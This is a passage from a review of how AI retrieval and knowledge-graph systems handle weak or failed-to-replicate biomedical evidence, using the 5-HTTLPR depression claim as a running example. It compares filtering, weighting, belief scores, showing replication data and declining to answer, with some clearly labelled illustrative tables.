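|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.7% | 32.6% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.6% | 44.5% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 45.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 40.5% | 34.0% | 43.0% |

Sun and colleagues report that filtering produced a gain of up to 11.4 points, but this is Llama's gain over unfiltered articles. Compared with using no articles, the gains are only 2.4 to 5.3 points, and choosing the best of four settings somewhat inflates them. Filtering mostly undid the damage caused by irrelevant or misleading articles. The models are small and old.

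META-RAG's step for removing disagreement could backfire on candidate genes. The method records each article as supporting or opposing a claim and gives every article the same statistical variance. If nine small studies support a link and one study of 400,000 people opposes it, removing the large study would reduce disagreement the most. META-RAG would keep that study only if its reliability score were high enough.

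In another approach, people check the claims that pass the filter. In *PathGeneLink*, Beniwal, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose links between gene activity and how tissue looks under a microscope, and to grade the published support for each link on four levels. Only links in the top two levels were eligible. Clinicians reviewed 333 proposals and kept 256, rewording 30 of them. The team then had a model apply these general statements to individual genes and compared its decisions with a clinician's.

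Database records about each gene made practically no difference on their own, as 51% of the links that the model accepted were right with them and 49% without them. Clinician-reviewed statements raised this to 72%, and supplying both raised it to 77%. Some of the improvement may have come from an easier question, because the statements told the model which gene function to look for, and the clinician judged that same function.

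Filtering evidence by quality requires grades, which a language model may have to assign. *Brain AI Scientist* (2026), a system for psychiatric brain imaging, prompts a model to rate a study's risk of bias, its inconsistency with other evidence and the likelihood of publication bias, using only sections of that study. A single paper doesn't contain enough information to judge the last two. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) describes a grader that also reads a study's registration and protocol, and links each judgement to a passage. The most common problems it found were with statistical power, selective reporting and analyses that researchers hadn't specified in advance. It would have less information about old candidate-gene studies, because few of them had a registered plan.

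How much harm filtering does depends on which records it removes and how well the model can answer without those records. The table compares two invented databases of 1,000 records each. It assumes that the model follows a record 95% of the time and otherwise gives its own answer.

| | Common disease | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| True entries | 300 | 800 |
| True entries left after filtering | 180 | 80 |
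| False entries left after filtering | 70 | 10 |
| Model's accuracy without a record | 70% | 30% |
| Accuracy with every entry | 32% | 78% |
| Accuracy after filtering | 70% | 35% |

For the common disease, removing 630 false entries is worth losing 120 true ones. For the rare disease, most of the true entries rest on case reports, which the filter rejects, and the model has too little other information to replace them. A filter that works well on common diseases could therefore do serious harm if a developer applied it to every disease. These numbers are illustrative, but the risk exists wherever good evidence is scarce for reasons unrelated to whether a claim is true.

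### Weighted links and belief scores

Weighting keeps every link but gives the weak ones less influence. When a model learns from a graph, its builders can multiply each link's contribution to the training error by a weight, so a link with weight 0.1 counts a tenth as much as one with weight 1. The weights could come from grades such as ClinGen's. A retrieval system could use the same weights to rank well-supported links higher.

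Proton, a recent model of brain disease, shows that large graphs are promising but that it is hard to measure what weighting adds. In *Graph AI generates neurological hypotheses validated in molecular, organoid, and clinical systems*, Noori, Polonuer and colleagues (2025) trained Proton on a graph of 7.4 million links from 36 datasets and vocabularies. An AI search agent found published support for 84% of the links around six major neurological diseases, but that support includes studies that may not replicate.

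The team compared Proton's ranking of genes related to Parkinson's disease with six genome-wide experiments on a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The ranking was significantly enriched for the experimental hits in five of the six, and it beat a simpler method in all six. Both methods used the same graph, so the comparison tests the model and not any grading of the links. To measure the effect of link weights, researchers would need to train the same model with and without them and compare the answers.

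Weighting loses fewer true findings than deletion, but a system that retrieves only the top 150 links would still drop many links with low weights. It would drop links for rare diseases most often if it ranked them against links for well-studied ones. Ranking links only against others for the same disease would reduce this problem.

A belief score can serve as a weight. INDRA, an open-source system that combines claims from text-mining programs and databases, assumes that each source makes random errors, which further sentences can correct, and systematic errors, which they can't. If a program extracts the same claim from *n* sentences, then

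belief = 1 − (*s* + *rⁿ*),

where *s* is the systematic error rate and *r* the random one. With illustrative rates of *s* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.3, one sentence gives a belief of 65%, three give 92% and ten give about 95%. When several sources report the claim, INDRA multiplies their error terms together before subtracting the result from 1.

The belief score helps catch misreadings, such as mistaking an eye scan for a gene. But it estimates whether the software read a claim correctly, not whether the claim is true. Dozens of papers report that 5-HTTLPR is linked to depression, so that claim's score could be close to the maximum. A true claim about a rare disease would score 65% if only one sentence supported it, and a 90% cutoff would exclude it. The probabilities that researchers fitted to L1000 experiments come closer to estimating whether a claim is true, at least for the direction of an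 effect.

### Showing the model study sizes and failed replications

A system can show the model what happened to weak claims instead of hiding them. In the most encouraging test of this, Gracia showed five models pairs of passages from EU legal acts, one as first published and the other as later corrected, and asked which was correct. Without labels, the models chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, close to chance. When each passage had a date and a label saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time. The smallest, Mistral 7B, was correct 65% of the time.

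The test was easy because the label almost gave the answer. Unlike an official correction, a failed replication has to be weighed against the original study. Still, the test shows that larger models readily use information about a text's status when they have it.

Grouping papers by study also helped. Krishna and colleagues gave models identifiers for the underlying trials and told them to combine reports from the same trial. In each of two later cases, GPT-5.5 counted a second paper as an independent study four times in five without this help and never with it, and it still gave credit to the trial that was independent. The effect on smaller models varied. A similar instruction might help when two candidate-gene papers analyse the same patients.

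In MedEvidence, the models were given the trial reports and still gave too much weight to weak ones, which suggests that raw details aren't enough. A record would probably work better if it stated the conclusion directly, for example, "two later studies, each with more than 30,000 people, found no association". None of these experiments used failed replications of genetic or microRNA findings, so how much this would help with those is unknown.

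Showing a model failed replications doesn't remove the original findings, but if the model is given only the words "failed to replicate", it may treat a small null study as decisive and reject a true finding. Each null result should therefore appear with its sample size and, ideally, the range of effects it rules out. For a rare disease, a large enough study may be impossible, and the record should include a note that nobody has been able to test the claim properly.

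### Declining to answer

A system can also decline to answer when the evidence is too weak, but models rarely do this without prompting. When Gracia asked five models about corrected passages of EU law without showing them the text, the models explicitly said they didn't know in only one of 295 answers, although more than half of the answers gave neither the original nor the corrected version of the rule.

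*CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) comes closest to testing whether AI systems notice weak evidence in medicine. It describes a system for diagnosing rare diseases that ranks possible diagnoses from a list of a patient's features and then checks its first choice. Software looks for hallmark features that the patient lacks and for known biological pathways that connect the suspected genes to the disease. A language model then confirms, flags or refutes the diagnosis, without changing the ranking.

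On about 1,100 published cases, the first-choice diagnosis was right for about 35% of all patients. It was right 51.4% of the time when the check confirmed it and 12.1% when the check refuted it. Answering only in confirmed cases would make the answers more reliable, but it would also withhold the 12.1% of refuted diagnoses that were correct.

The losses might be uneven. The pathway data cover about three quarters of the relevant genes, and most of those left out are poorly studied or don't code for proteins. A patient with a disease linked to one of those genes may be less likely to get a confirmed diagnosis, even if the first choice is right. If the unconfirmed diagnosis were shown with a warning, a specialist could still see it and order another test. Chen tested diagnosis from patients' features, so the results don't show how well a system could decline questions about disputed gene associations.

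### One question, three answers

Suppose a patient asks whether the short form of 5-HTTLPR, the serotonin transporter variant, raises the risk of depression. The table shows how three systems might answer. The answers and the database score are invented, but the study results in the last row are real.

| What the system retrieves | Its answer |
|---|---|
| A link between SLC6A4 (the serotonin transporter gene) and depression | Yes. The serotonin transporter gene is associated with depression, and the short form of the variant raises the risk. |
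| The same link, with a DisGeNET-style score of 0.60 | Probably yes. The association has a fairly high evidence score, with support from two curated databases and more than ten papers. |
| The same link and score, with the two large null studies | Probably not by any amount that would matter to you. Early studies, often with only a few hundred people, reported a link. Later research with samples of up to 443,264 people found no association with any of its measures of depression. An analysis of 38,802 people also found no good evidence that the variant makes people more vulnerable to stress. A very small effect is still possible, and both studies covered only people of European ancestry. |

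The second answer is arguably worse than the first. The score makes the claim look tested, but under the version 7 formula, 0.5 of the 0.60 comes from appearing in two curated databases and 0.1 from the number of papers. The score also applies to the whole gene, while the patient asked about one variant. A cutoff of 0.5 would keep this link but could exclude a real association that has rarely been studied.

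The third answer needs only two more records, but the database must have a place to store them. A strong model might give a similar answer from memory because this failure is well known, but for an obscure gene the model would need a curator to have recorded the null studies.
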